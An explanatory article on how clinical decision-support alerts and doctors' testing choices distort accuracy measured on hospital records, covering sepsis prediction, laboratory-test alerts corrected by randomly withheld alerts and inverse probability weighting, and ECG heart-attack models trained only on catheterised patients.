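# Selective labels and feedback loops in clinical decision support: why accuracy measured on hospital records misleads

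## How an alert changes the records used to judge it

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient (age, diagnoses, pulse, laboratory results) to estimate the chance that the patient has a disease or will have an event such as a heart attack or a return to hospital. Hospitals use these models for clinical decision support, in which software in the electronic health record computes a score and shows a nurse or doctor an alert when the score crosses a threshold. The software company Epic Systems sells a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By Epic's own count, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version by August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

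Evaluators usually judge a model by comparing its scores with the outcomes in the hospital's records. The same method works well for weather forecasts, because a forecast affects neither the rain nor how it is measured. In a hospital, however, clinicians decide which tests to order, which affects which diseases are found, and they respond to alerts in order to change what happens next. The measured accuracy can therefore be too high, too low, or correct for a different group of patients from the one on which the hospital uses the model.

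### From a score to a database entry

An imaginary patient of 70 is on a ward after bowel surgery, where software recomputes her sepsis score every 15 minutes. As her pulse rises and her blood pressure drifts down, the score passes the threshold and an alert appears. A doctor orders a blood culture (a laboratory search for bacteria) and starts antibiotics. The next day the patient is better. Months later an analyst extracts her row from the database. It contains a high score, an alert, a culture, antibiotics, and a yes or no for sepsis.

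The last column may be wrong. Perhaps she had an infection that would have damaged her kidneys by evening, and the antibiotics stopped it. Her organs never failed, so the column is marked "no" and the analyst counts the alert as a false alarm. Or perhaps she was only dehydrated, which had already strained her kidneys. A culture, antibiotics and poor kidney results together meet a common computer definition of sepsis, so the column is marked "yes" and the analyst counts the alert as a success. If the doctor had looked at her and ordered nothing, the record might have shown no infection even if she had one.

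The analyst wants to know what would have happened to the patient without the care that the alert prompted, but no database records this.

### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 patients

A worked example from Alonzo (2014), *Verification Bias*, illustrates the usual measures. Of 1,000 people, 100 have a disease. A test flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy people. The first two columns below show Alonzo's counts. The other two apply invented effects of treatment and of diagnosis to the same 1,000 people.

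| | Every outcome known, nobody treated | Only a tenth of unflagged patients tested | Treatment prevents half the cases among flagged patients | Orders after alerts give 30 healthy patients the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, disease recorded | 80 | 80 | 40 | 110 |
| Flagged, no disease recorded | 90 | 90 | 130 | 60 |
| Not flagged, disease recorded | 20 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, no disease recorded | 810 | 81 | 810 | 810 |
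| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% | 67% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% | 86% | 93% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 47% | 24% | 65% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 80 of 100. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, here 810 of 900. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Even in the first column, PPV is under half (80 of 170) because patients without the outcome far outnumber those with it.

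AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For a test with only two possible results, AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity.

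A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong risks, so evaluators also check calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A model that gave every flagged patient a risk of 47% and everyone else 2.4% would be perfectly calibrated in the first column. If doctors offer a biopsy to every man whose predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%, a miscalibrated model that overestimates risk will lead to many needless biopsies, as Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

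### Three routes from the alert to a wrong figure

The first way an alert can change the records is by preventing an outcome from being recorded. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, consider software that predicts the result of a blood test when a doctor orders it. If the predicted result is nearly certain, an alert suggests skipping the test. A doctor who agrees spares the patient a blood draw, but also removes the only result that could have confirmed the prediction. The model still scores every order, so its deployment population includes every patient for whom the test is ordered, but the recorded results come disproportionately from patients for whom the model's predictions were less certain.

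In the table's second column, every flagged patient gets the definitive test, but only one in ten of the others does. Eighteen of the 20 missed cases are therefore not counted, which raises measured sensitivity to 98%. Most of the correctly cleared patients are not counted either, so measured specificity falls to 47%. PPV does not change because it depends only on flagged patients, all of whom had the test.

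In the second route, the intervention changes the outcome itself, even when no data are missing. Many hospitals score patients at discharge for their risk of readmission, and a nurse phones those at high risk. If the calls work, some patients who would have returned stay at home, and the record correctly shows no readmission. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) calls the resulting error outcome bias. In the third column of the table, a treatment that prevents half the cases among flagged patients cuts PPV from 47% to 24% and makes a perfectly calibrated model appear to overstate their risk twofold. A treatment that always worked would reduce measured sensitivity to zero.

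Leaving out the treated patients does not fix this. If a fixed threshold decides who gets the call, everyone above it has been treated, so only patients with low scores remain. Chen and colleagues observe that this replaces outcome bias with selection bias. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling, as when a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw life support and the patient dies.

The third route applies when clinicians' own actions are part of the recorded definition of a disease. Sepsis is the standard example. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if organ dysfunction and suspected infection occurred at about the same time. Organ dysfunction meant a rise of at least two points on a standard scale of organ failure. Suspected infection meant a culture of some body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, with the first dose given between 72 hours before and 24 hours after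 the culture order. This second condition depends on what clinicians do. The model's alerts were live at all four health systems in the study, so any alert that prompted a culture and antibiotics helped the patient meet the definition used to judge whether the alert was correct.

In the last column of the table, an arbitrary 30 of the 90 false alarms become recorded diagnoses in this way, and every measure improves although the model has not changed. The real number is hard to find, partly because the same antibiotics can also prevent the organ dysfunction that the definition requires, which lowers measured accuracy. The final count of cases does not show how large each effect is.

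### Doctors chose whom to test before there were alerts

Some of this distortion long predates decision-support software, because doctors have always chosen whom to send for expensive or invasive tests. For example, a narrowed coronary artery can be confirmed only by angiography, in which a cardiologist threads a tube towards the heart and injects dye. Doctors choose patients for angiography based on symptoms, blood tests and their impression at the bedside. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, stress that a model reading only the electrocardiogram has none of this information, so the patients with a confirmed diagnosis differ from the rest in ways that the model's inputs do not capture.

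Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978 as work-up bias. Begg and Greenes named it verification bias in 1983 and proposed a correction, which takes the disease rate among patients with a given result who also had the definitive test and applies it to everyone with that result. Alonzo works through a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, all of whom had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart under strain. Doctors sent 62.5% of those with a positive scan to angiography, but only 6.9% of those with a negative one. The scan's sensitivity was 74% among the 78 patients who had angiography, but 24% after the correction.

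Neither figure is very reliable. Of the 28 patients who had angiography despite a negative scan, 15 had coronary disease, so the correction assumes that more than half of the 379 untested patients with negative scans had it too. The doctors presumably had a particular reason to worry about those 28, and if so, 24% is too low. The correction is sound only when the recorded data account for the choice of whom to test, and here they probably did not.

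Computer scientists encountered the same problem in court decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with coining the term "selective labels" in 2017. Labels are selective when the record contains outcomes only for people who received a particular earlier decision. Their paper, *The Selective Labels Problem*, starts with the example of bail. Whether a defendant fails to return to court can be observed only if the judge releases them, so a program for predicting missed court dates has no outcomes to learn from for people who stayed in jail. Lakkaraju and colleagues focused especially on decisions that rest on information missing from the data, and tried to work around that gap by comparing lenient decision-makers with strict ones.

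De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) express this consequence in symbols in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, where *X* is the facts available to the model, *Y* is the outcome and *D* = 1 is the decision that makes the outcome visible. A hospital wants P(*Y* | *X*), the risk for anyone with those facts. A model trained on the records instead estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the risk for people with those facts whom somebody chose to test. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, the records contain no outcomes for those patients, and the model's scores for them are extrapolated from other patients.

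This kind of selection distorts measured accuracy differently from selection by an alert. Suppose doctors, relying on signs the model doesn't use, test all 100 sick people in Alonzo's example and a random half of the 900 healthy ones. Sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and 90%, but PPV rises from 47% to 64% and the model seems to underestimate risk. This is nearly the reverse of the second column, where testing depended on the flag. Corbin and colleagues found the same difference in simulations. Real clinicians respond to both the patient and the alert, so an evaluator should expect a mixture of the two distortions.

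The hospital can tell exactly which scores set off an alert because the threshold is written in the software, whereas doctors' reasons for ordering a test are often not recorded in any database. The hospital can also withhold some alerts at random and then use inverse probability weighting, which weights each recorded outcome by one divided by its chance of being recorded. Computing the scores without showing them to clinicians, called silent running, removes the alert's influence entirely, but clinicians still choose whom to test.

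Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's second model silently over 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they applied, and the share of encounters that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. Clinicians saw no alerts, so alerts cannot explain the spread. Some of the spread must arise because the definitions pick out different patients at different times, but the definitions also differ in how much they rely on cultures and antibiotics, which clinicians decide whether to order.

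### What the evaluator wants to know

Whether an accuracy figure is wrong depends on what it is supposed to measure. A hospital deciding which patients to telephone after discharge wants to find the people who would come back if nobody called, so it needs accuracy for untreated outcomes. Every readmission that a call prevents distorts this measurement, because the records show only that the patient did not come back.

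A hospital planning its beds, by contrast, needs to know how many patients will come back given the calls it already makes, so a prevented readmission counts as a correct outcome. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this quantity risk under current care. They accept it for planning but warn against using it to decide on treatment. Their best-known example is a model of death from pneumonia, meant to identify patients who could safely stay at home. It gave people with asthma a low risk. They did die less often in the records, because hospitals had treated them intensively, and sending them home based on the score would have taken away the care that kept them alive. Current care also changes when an alert goes live, so an accuracy figure from the year before was measured under somewhat different care.

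Neither kind of accuracy measures benefit to patients. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend testing for it in a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign some hospitals to use the model while the others carry on as before, then compare how the patients fare. A model with an excellent AUROC may show no benefit in such a trial because its alerts concern patients whom doctors are already treating. Another may show a benefit in the same year that its measured PPV halves, if the PPV fell because the alerts helped to prevent the illnesses they predicted.

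## Laboratory alerts that remove their own test results

An alert that advises against a blood test, such as one for sodium, does not change what the test would have found, so it distorts the records only by removing results from them.

Hospitals have good reason to want such alerts. In *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests*, Xu, Hom and colleagues (2019) cite estimates that 25% to 50% of inpatient testing is medically unnecessary. The harms include broken sleep and anaemia from repeated blood draws. Xu and colleagues counted 792,397 orders that repeated a test within 24 hours among the 20 tests that Stanford's hospital ordered most often between mid-2014 and mid-2017.

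Many of the results were also predictable. Using only information available before the order, their models separated normal from abnormal results with an AUROC of 0.92 for both sodium and troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. For potassium, the model predicted that 87% of results would be normal, and 92% of those predictions were right. That is only four percentage points better than predicting that every result would be normal, since 88% of all potassium results were.

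### Real orders, simulated alerts

Corbin and colleagues used Stanford's records to work out how such an alert would affect its own measured accuracy. They trained three neural networks to predict whether a haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells), troponin or sodium result would fall outside the normal range. For each test, they sampled 10,000 orders a year from 2015 to 2020. They trained the models on the first four years, chose the best version of each using 2019, and evaluated those versions on 2020. In the 2020 sample, 79% of haematocrit results were abnormal, compared with 57% for troponin and 27% for sodium.

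The patients, orders and results are real, but the deployment is simulated, so no doctor saw an alert. The researchers took the 2020 orders, deleted the results of those that would have set off an alert, and calculated AUROC from the rest. They still had the deleted results, so they could compare this figure with the true AUROC, which a hospital with a live alert cannot do.

The simulated alert fires when the predicted chance of an abnormal result is above an upper limit or below 100% minus that limit. With a limit of 90%, it fires above 90% or below 10%. The alert can therefore advise against a test that is very likely to come back abnormal, on the grounds that the doctor would learn little from it.

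### Three classes of selection

How missing results affect measured accuracy depends on why they are missing. To show this, Corbin and colleagues first built a simpler simulation of 10,000 patients. Each patient has two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, drawn uniformly from −2 to 2. The chance of the outcome is 1/(1 + e^−(*x*₁ + *x*₂)), so a patient with two zeros has a 50% risk and a patient with two ones has an 88% risk. The model is this same formula, so its predicted risks are exactly right. Its AUROC is still only 0.84, because some patients at 88% risk don't have the outcome and some at 12% risk have it.

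The researchers then hid some of the outcomes in five ways, which they sorted into three classes with names borrowed from the statisticians Little and Rubin. In "selection completely at random", nothing about the patient affects whether the outcome is recorded. In "selection at random", despite its name, the chance of recording depends on the features, the facts the model uses. In "selection not at random", it depends on the label, which is the outcome itself.

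| Outcomes that remain | Selection depends on | Sensitivity | PPV | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 75% | 75% | 0.84 | Correct |
| A random half | Nothing | 75% | 75% | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases, with risks near 50% | Features | 63% | 63% | 0.68 | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases, with risks near 0% or 100% | Features | 85% | 85% | 0.91 | Correct |
| Everyone without the outcome, half of those with it | Label | 75% | 61% | 0.84 | Model seems to overestimate risk |
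| Everyone with the outcome, half of those without it | Label | 75% | 86% | 0.84 | Model seems to underestimate risk |

Losing a random half of the outcomes only makes the AUROC estimate less precise. Losing outcomes based on patients' features does more harm, because AUROC depends on which patients are available to compare. If mostly hard cases remain, a typical comparison is between patients with predicted risks of 55% and 45%, and the model often ranks such pairs wrongly. If mostly easy cases remain, the predicted risks are more like 95% and 5%. The same model scores 0.68 in the first set of records and 0.91 in the second.

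Calibration is preserved because it compares predicted risk with the outcome rate among patients with the same score. If four-fifths of patients with a predicted risk of 90% have their outcomes hidden, without regard to what those outcomes were, about 90% of the remaining patients still have the outcome. In symbols, P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1) = P(*Y* | *X*), where *D* = 1 again marks a patient whose outcome is visible. Calibration estimates only become less precise at scores where few outcomes remain.

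Selection on the label has the opposite effect. If a random half of the patients with the outcome disappear from the records, the rest still rank the same against the other patients, on average, so AUROC does not change. But at any given score, the ratio of patients with the outcome to patients without it halves. In a group with a true risk of 80%, that ratio falls from four to one to two to one, so a model that correctly predicted 80% appears to overestimate a risk of 67%. PPV falls for the same reason, for example from 75% to 60%.

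In these simulations the model was correct from the start, and only the evaluation was distorted. A model trained on the distorted records would learn to predict 67% for that group. Because its predictions would match those records, its calibration plot would look fine even though the model underestimated the real risk, as Corbin and colleagues warn.

The laboratory alert filters out tests using a score that the model computes from patient features, and the results of the remaining tests are harder to predict. A hospital that switches it on should therefore expect measured AUROC to fall and calibration to hold. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses the same principle to monitor models that prompt treatment, checking calibration only among patients whom clinicians left untreated. The method needs no estimate of how often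 clinicians follow the model. It can detect a change in calibration even when clinicians base decisions on unrecorded facts, provided that the resulting bias stays constant over time. Applied to laboratory alerts, it would have few test results to check at the scores that trigger the alert, because doctors cancel nearly every test there.

### Weighting the results that remain

Recovering AUROC requires inverse probability weighting. Suppose order *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of producing a recorded result, and let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the model's prediction for that order is right and 0 if it is wrong. The hospital wants the average of *m*ᵢ over all orders but knows *m*ᵢ only for orders with a recorded result.

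If the result is recorded, count the order as *m*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ. If it is missing, count zero. The expected count is *p*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × 0, which equals *m*ᵢ. A single order may count for far too much or for nothing, but over many orders the errors cancel. Corbin and colleagues divide the total by the sum of the weights, so with both sums running over recorded results only:

estimated accuracy = Σ(*m*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) ÷ Σ(1/*p*ᵢ)

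In Alonzo's example, only a tenth of the unflagged people had the definitive test, so each of their results gets a weight of 10, while each flagged person's result gets a weight of 1. The weighting turns the 2 recorded missed cases back into 20 and the 81 correctly cleared people back into 810. This corrects sensitivity from 98% to 80% and specificity from 47% to 90%.

AUROC has no value for a single patient, so the evaluator calculates weighted sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold, plots them as a curve and measures the area beneath it. Weighting brought AUROC back to 0.84 in all five simulated scenarios and corrected the other measures too. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* finds the same for studies that measure a substance in only a chosen sample of a larger group of patients. Ignoring how the researchers chose the sample can severely bias AUROC, and weighting by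 the inverse of the sampling probability removes the bias.

The method works only if the probabilities are right and none of them is zero. The researchers wrote the selection rules for their simulations, so they knew every *p*ᵢ exactly. That is a generous assumption when selection depends on the label, because the evaluator would have to know how much more likely a sick patient is to be tested than a healthy one. It is also hard to meet when doctors choose patients partly on clinical information that the model lacks, the situation that Schubert and colleagues study in heart-attack prediction. If doctors follow every laboratory alert, the probability for those orders is zero and there are no results to weight.

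### Why observed compliance is a poor basis for weights

Doctors ignore many alerts, so some of the test results still arrive. An obvious correction would use the compliance rate to weight these results. If doctors cancel 80% of the tests that an alert advises against, each test they run anyway would get a weight of 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5.

Corbin and colleagues advise against estimating an alert's error rate by scaling up from the tests that were run, because doctors sometimes override an alert for reasons that aren't in the record. For example, if 1,000 alerts predict a normal result and 950 are correct, doctors might cancel 800 of the tests and run the other 200. If they run them for the patients who look unwell, those 200 might include 30 of the 50 abnormal results. Scaling up from 200 tests to 1,000 turns 30 errors into 150, which gives an error rate of 15% when the true rate is 5%.

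Compliance also varies widely between tests. A Croatian university hospital introduced alerts against repeating tests too soon, and *Effectiveness of minimum retesting intervals in managing repetitive laboratory testing* reports that doctors cancelled 13% of the 106,780 tests concerned. They cancelled 8.9% of the blood-cell and clotting tests but 48.3% of the autoimmunity tests. An evaluator who applied the 13% average to every test would give each remaining autoimmunity result a weight of 1.15, but the correct weight at a 48.3% cancellation rate is 1.93. The effect of alerts also varies between hospitals. *Initiative to reduce unnecessary routine daily testing of complete blood counts* (2024) covers 11 American hospitals that used an alert against repeat blood counts. Clinicians acted on 20% of the alerts overall, but repeat tests fell by a statistically significant amount at only six hospitals,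 where the fall ranged from 10% to 48.9%.

An evaluator could calculate separate rates for each test and hospital, but they would go out of date. Feng and colleagues (2022) point out that clinicians' trust in a model changes with experience, in ways that are hard to anticipate. A more accurate model makes evaluation harder. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that as accuracy rises, it becomes more likely that some kinds of patients will almost never receive one of the two possible decisions. For laboratory alerts, that would mean tests which doctors almost never run once the model has advised against them.

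### Withholding some alerts at random

Corbin and colleagues' solution is to have the hospital create the exceptions itself, by lottery. With a withholding rate of 5%, it works as follows:

1. A doctor orders a test, and the model predicts the chance of an abnormal result.
2. If the prediction falls between the two limits, no alert is due. The laboratory runs the test, and the result gets a weight of 1.
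3. If the prediction falls outside the limits, the software draws a random number. In 5% of cases it withholds the alert, the test goes ahead, and the result gets a weight of 1/0.05, or 20.
4. In the other 95% the doctor sees the alert. The evaluator treats the result as missing, even if the doctor overrides the alert and the laboratory runs the test.

The last step discards real results because doctors selected them for their own reasons. Without them, only the model's score and the lottery determine which orders count, and the hospital knows the lottery's odds because it set them. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to make assumptions about doctors' reasoning.

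Corbin and colleagues tested the method by varying first the alert limit and then the withholding rate, repeating the simulation 1,000 times at each setting. With withholding fixed at 5%, they lowered the upper limit from 99% to 51%. Unweighted AUROC fell at first, as the easiest cases disappeared, then rose back towards the true value. It recovered because nearly every order qualifies for an alert at the lowest limits. If 1,980 of 2,000 orders qualify, withholding 5% of alerts at random leaves 99 results from those orders and 20 from the orders that needed no alert, so the recorded results are close to a random sample. Weighted AUROC matched the true value on average at every limit.

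They then fixed the limit at 90% and reduced the withholding rate from 99% to 1%. As the software withheld fewer alerts, unweighted AUROC fell further below the true value. The weighted estimates stayed centred on the true value but varied more as the weights grew.

Unweighted AUROC underestimated the true value by up to 20%. If that figure is a relative difference, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.72. A hospital that did not know the cause might conclude that the model had deteriorated and switch off an alert that was working as intended.

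That figure is close to an upper bound for a real hospital, because the simulation discards the result of every alerted order, as if doctors always obeyed. At the compliance rates in the Croatian and American hospitals, at least four-fifths of those results would still reach the database, so the shortfall should be much smaller. But compliance can be high. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* (Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested an alert at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) against repeating HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, within 30 days. The alert interrupted doctors and removed the order unless they chose to keep it. Doctors signed 18 orders for the 172 patients assigned to the alert, compared with 104 for the 161 patients assigned to no alert.

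### What the lottery costs

Withholding an alert subjects the patient to, at most, a blood test that the doctor had already decided to order, so the larger drawback is statistical. Withholding alerts is easier to justify than a trial or a pause of a treatment programme, where some patients go without care that might help them.

Suppose that 1,000 orders qualify for an alert and another 1,000 do not. If the system withholds the alert for 5% of the qualifying orders, the evaluator gets 50 results from the first group, each with a weight of 20, and 1,000 from the second, each with a weight of 1. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted results that would give the same precision. A standard approximation is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The weights add up to 2,000 and their squares add up to 1,000 × 1 + 50 × 400 = 21,000, so the effective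 sample size is 4,000,000 ÷ 21,000, or about 190, even though the evaluator has 1,050 results.

| Alerts withheld | Alerts shown | Usable results | Weight of each withheld order | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 1,010 | 100 | 40 |
| 5% | 950 | 1,050 | 20 | 190 |
| 20% | 800 | 1,200 | 5 | 667 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,500 | 2 | 1,333 |

With an effective sample of 190, an estimated accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points either way. If all 2,000 results were available, the margin would be about 2 points. Matching that precision at 5% withholding would take about 21,000 orders. That could take years for a rarely ordered test, but a large hospital can collect that many orders for a common one. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) reports that clinicians at Stanford ordered full blood counts for 18,982 different patients in five weeks of early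 2023.

The effective sample size can still be too optimistic, because the estimated error rate depends heavily on a few surprising results. If the alerts are right 95% of the time, 50 withheld orders will contain two or three wrong predictions on average, each representing 20. By chance there might be one, which would suggest an error rate of 2%, or five, which would suggest 10%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, tested how well statistical correction works in cancer screening, where few people with a normal screening result go on to have a biopsy. They simulated studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test and the true AUROC was 0.75. The corrected estimates had little bias, averaging 0.76, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, about the spread expected from a fully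 verified study of 100 people. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time, so they understated this uncertainty.

Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in a published study of 6,691 men, which had reported a corrected AUROC of 0.86 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer in men under 60. They roughly calculated that one more cancer among the men with very low PSA would have reduced it to 0.78. Giving more people the definitive test helps only if it finds more of the rare missed cases. In one version of their simulation, 60% of participants had the definitive test, but almost none of those with low scores did, and the AUROC estimates still ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. A hospital choosing a withholding rate should therefore estimate how many wrong predictions it will catch, as well as how many results it will collect.

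Randomising can speed up or slow down the detection of a failing model. Feng and colleagues (2023) simulated a hospital that uses a readmission model to decide who gets a follow-up appointment. They compared clinicians who closely followed the model with a lottery that favoured its advice less strongly. The lottery sped up detection if the model had become worse for patients with an appointment, the less common decision. If the model had become worse for patients without one, the lottery slowed detection because it had given some of those patients appointments. Withholding laboratory alerts avoids this trade-off, since each withheld alert can only add a usable result.

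### Lotteries in working hospitals

Hospitals can already run such a lottery. *DEPLOYR* describes Stanford's system for connecting researchers' models to its live health record. The system can randomise whether a doctor sees a prediction, so that evaluators can weight the results. In the study, the team ran 12 laboratory models without showing doctors the predictions. All 12 had a lower AUROC than on the historical records, falling from 0.88 to 0.83 for haemoglobin, from 0.79 to 0.71 for sodium and from 0.80 to 0.79 for calcium.

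No doctor saw these predictions, so alerts cannot have removed the easy cases. The researchers suggest that the patients or their care had changed since the historical records, that some data in the research database were not available when the order was placed, and that the two databases did not match perfectly. A hospital that compared AUROC after launch with the historical figure would blame the effects of these differences on the alert or on the model's decline, so the AUROC from the silent period is a better baseline.

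Stanford has since tried an alert of this kind on its wards. *SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes Corbin and Chen, reports a randomised pilot across 9,270 admissions in eight units of two hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient's next blood count would be stable. Patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert, against 1.82 in the comparison group, a reduction of 15% with no adverse effect on the safety outcomes. The reduction is useful, but clinicians followed the alerts far less than in the simulation, which assumed they always would.

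The UCLA trial showed that withholding an alert does not guarantee a test result. Its software randomised patients when a doctor began to enter an order, and in the group without alerts, the number of orders signed was only 65% of the number of patients. Some doctors had presumably changed their minds or noticed the earlier result. If the abandoned orders differ from the signed ones, doctors' choices again bias the estimate, which the lottery was meant to prevent. The lottery could instead be held when the doctor signs the order, which is when the silent models at Stanford ran. This should lose few results, because doctors in the group without alerts cancelled none of the orders they had signed.

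Even a perfect lottery covers only the tests that doctors order, so the weighted AUROC describes how well the model predicts sodium results for patients whose doctors wanted a sodium test. For an alert that appears only when someone places an order, these are all the patients the model would be used on, though the group may shrink if doctors learn from the alerts to stop placing such orders. Corbin and colleagues also mention the opposite use, in which a model suggests extra tests for patients whose results are uncertain. Those patients have no order from which an alert could be withheld, and weighting the existing results cannot show how accurate the model would be for them.

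## Heart-attack prediction learned only from patients doctors tested

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a harmless test that records the heart's electrical activity for about ten seconds through electrodes on the skin. Several research groups have trained models to detect signs of a blocked coronary artery in ECGs. Training these models requires ECGs from patients whose arteries a doctor has examined.

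The definitive test is angiography (cardiac catheterisation), during which the cardiologist can also insert a stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blocked artery open. Doctors use it sparingly because it is expensive and can cause a stroke. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in the appendix to *Diagnosing Physician Error*, put the cost at $28,000 and the stroke risk at 0.44%. In the emergency department they studied, about 250,000 visits led to 3,080 catheterisations. Doctors choose patients for the test partly from the ECG, but also from information that an ECG model lacks.

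Researchers often build ECG models from patients who had catheterisation. Trivedi, Chiu and colleagues did this for long-standing coronary disease in *Deep learning on electrocardiogram waveforms to stratify risk* (2025). Schubert and colleagues asked what happens when such a model scores the much larger group of patients whom doctors never sent for the procedure.

The answer depends on which disease the model learns to detect. Acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, has three standard types:

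- ST-elevation heart attack produces a characteristic rise in one segment of the ECG trace, and doctors define it by that rise.
- Non-ST-elevation heart attack damages the muscle, which releases troponin into the blood, but the ECG may look normal.
- Unstable angina starves the muscle without causing damage that a troponin test can detect, and here too the ECG may look normal.

Some cardiologists prefer a newer category, occlusion heart attack, in which an artery suddenly becomes almost completely blocked. Such a blockage often causes recognisable ECG changes even without the classic rise.

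### How a normal ECG comes to signal disease

A doctor who orders an invasive test despite a normal ECG usually has some other reason to worry. Among tested patients, a normal ECG therefore suggests that such a reason existed, and a model trained only on these patients can learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign.

Schubert and colleagues derive this by splitting the disease into a part that the ECG shows and a hidden part that is equally common whatever the ECG shows. Consider all patients with one particular ECG pattern. Let *a* be the chance that doctors test a patient who has the hidden disease, and *b* the chance that they test one who does not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hidden disease in a tested patient is *a* times its probability before testing, divided by the overall chance of being tested. The probability of no hidden disease has the same form with *b* in place of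 *a*. Dividing one by the other cancels the overall chance of testing and leaves the odds:

odds among the tested = odds among everyone × *a*/*b*

odds among the untested = odds among everyone × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)

If doctors pick up signs of the hidden disease, *a* is larger than *b*, and hidden disease is more common among tested patients than untested ones. The ratio *a*/*b* is close to 1 for alarming ECGs, because doctors test most of those patients anyway, and largest where the ECG gives doctors no reason to test. This variation can distort the ranking, whereas a constant ratio would do it little harm.

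Schubert and colleagues set up their simulation so that hidden disease affects 31.8% of patients. Among the rest, the risk of visible disease rises from 5% at the weakest ECG signal to 35% at the strongest. Doctors can see a symptom that the model cannot, and it occurs in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of other patients. Doctors test 90% of patients who have the symptom and between 5% and 90% of those who don't, depending on the ECG.

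Of 1,000 patients with the weakest ECG signal, 318 have hidden disease and 682 do not. Doctors test 81.5% of the 318, which is 259 people, and 13.5% of the 682, which is 92. Hidden disease is therefore present in 259 of the 351 tested patients, or 74%, but in only 59 of the 649 untested ones, or 9%. The same arithmetic at other signal strengths gives:

| ECG signal | *a* | *b* | Hidden disease, tested | Hidden disease, untested | Any disease, tested | Any disease, untested |
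|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 81.5% | 13.5% | 74% | 9% | 75% | 14% |
| Middling | 86% | 52% | 44% | 12% | 55% | 30% |
| Strongest | 90% | 90% | 32% | 32% | 56% | 56% |

Among tested patients, those with the weakest ECG signal have the highest risk, so a model correctly gives them the highest scores. But among untested patients, risk rises steadily with the signal, so the same scores rank them in nearly the reverse order of their actual risk.

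In Corbin and colleagues' simulations, losing half of the patients with the outcome left AUROC unchanged because those patients were equally likely to be lost at every score. In the heart-attack data, the chance of being tested depends on the hidden disease and the ECG together, which damages both calibration and ranking.

### How far the simulation carries

Schubert and colleagues calculated the ideal risk scores for the tested population directly, so model-fitting errors do not affect the result. They varied how closely doctors' choices followed the rules above, from random to fully targeted testing. With 70% of disease hidden, AUROC among the untested fell sharply once testing was about 40% targeted. It dropped below chance (0.5) near 60% and reached 0.38 under fully targeted testing. In a second set of runs, they kept testing fully targeted and varied the hidden share. AUROC fell below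 0.5 once roughly 35% to 40% of disease was hidden. A score for the visible disease alone stayed above chance in both sets.

About 45% of these patients have the disease, and doctors test 63% of them. Disease and testing are both rarer in an emergency department, so almost all the distortion there is in the tested group. Suppose that 2% of patients with normal ECGs have hidden disease, and that doctors catheterise 10% of patients with hidden disease and 1% of those without it. The formula gives hidden disease in 17% of tested patients and 1.8% of untested patients. The rate in the untested group is therefore close to the overall rate of 2%.

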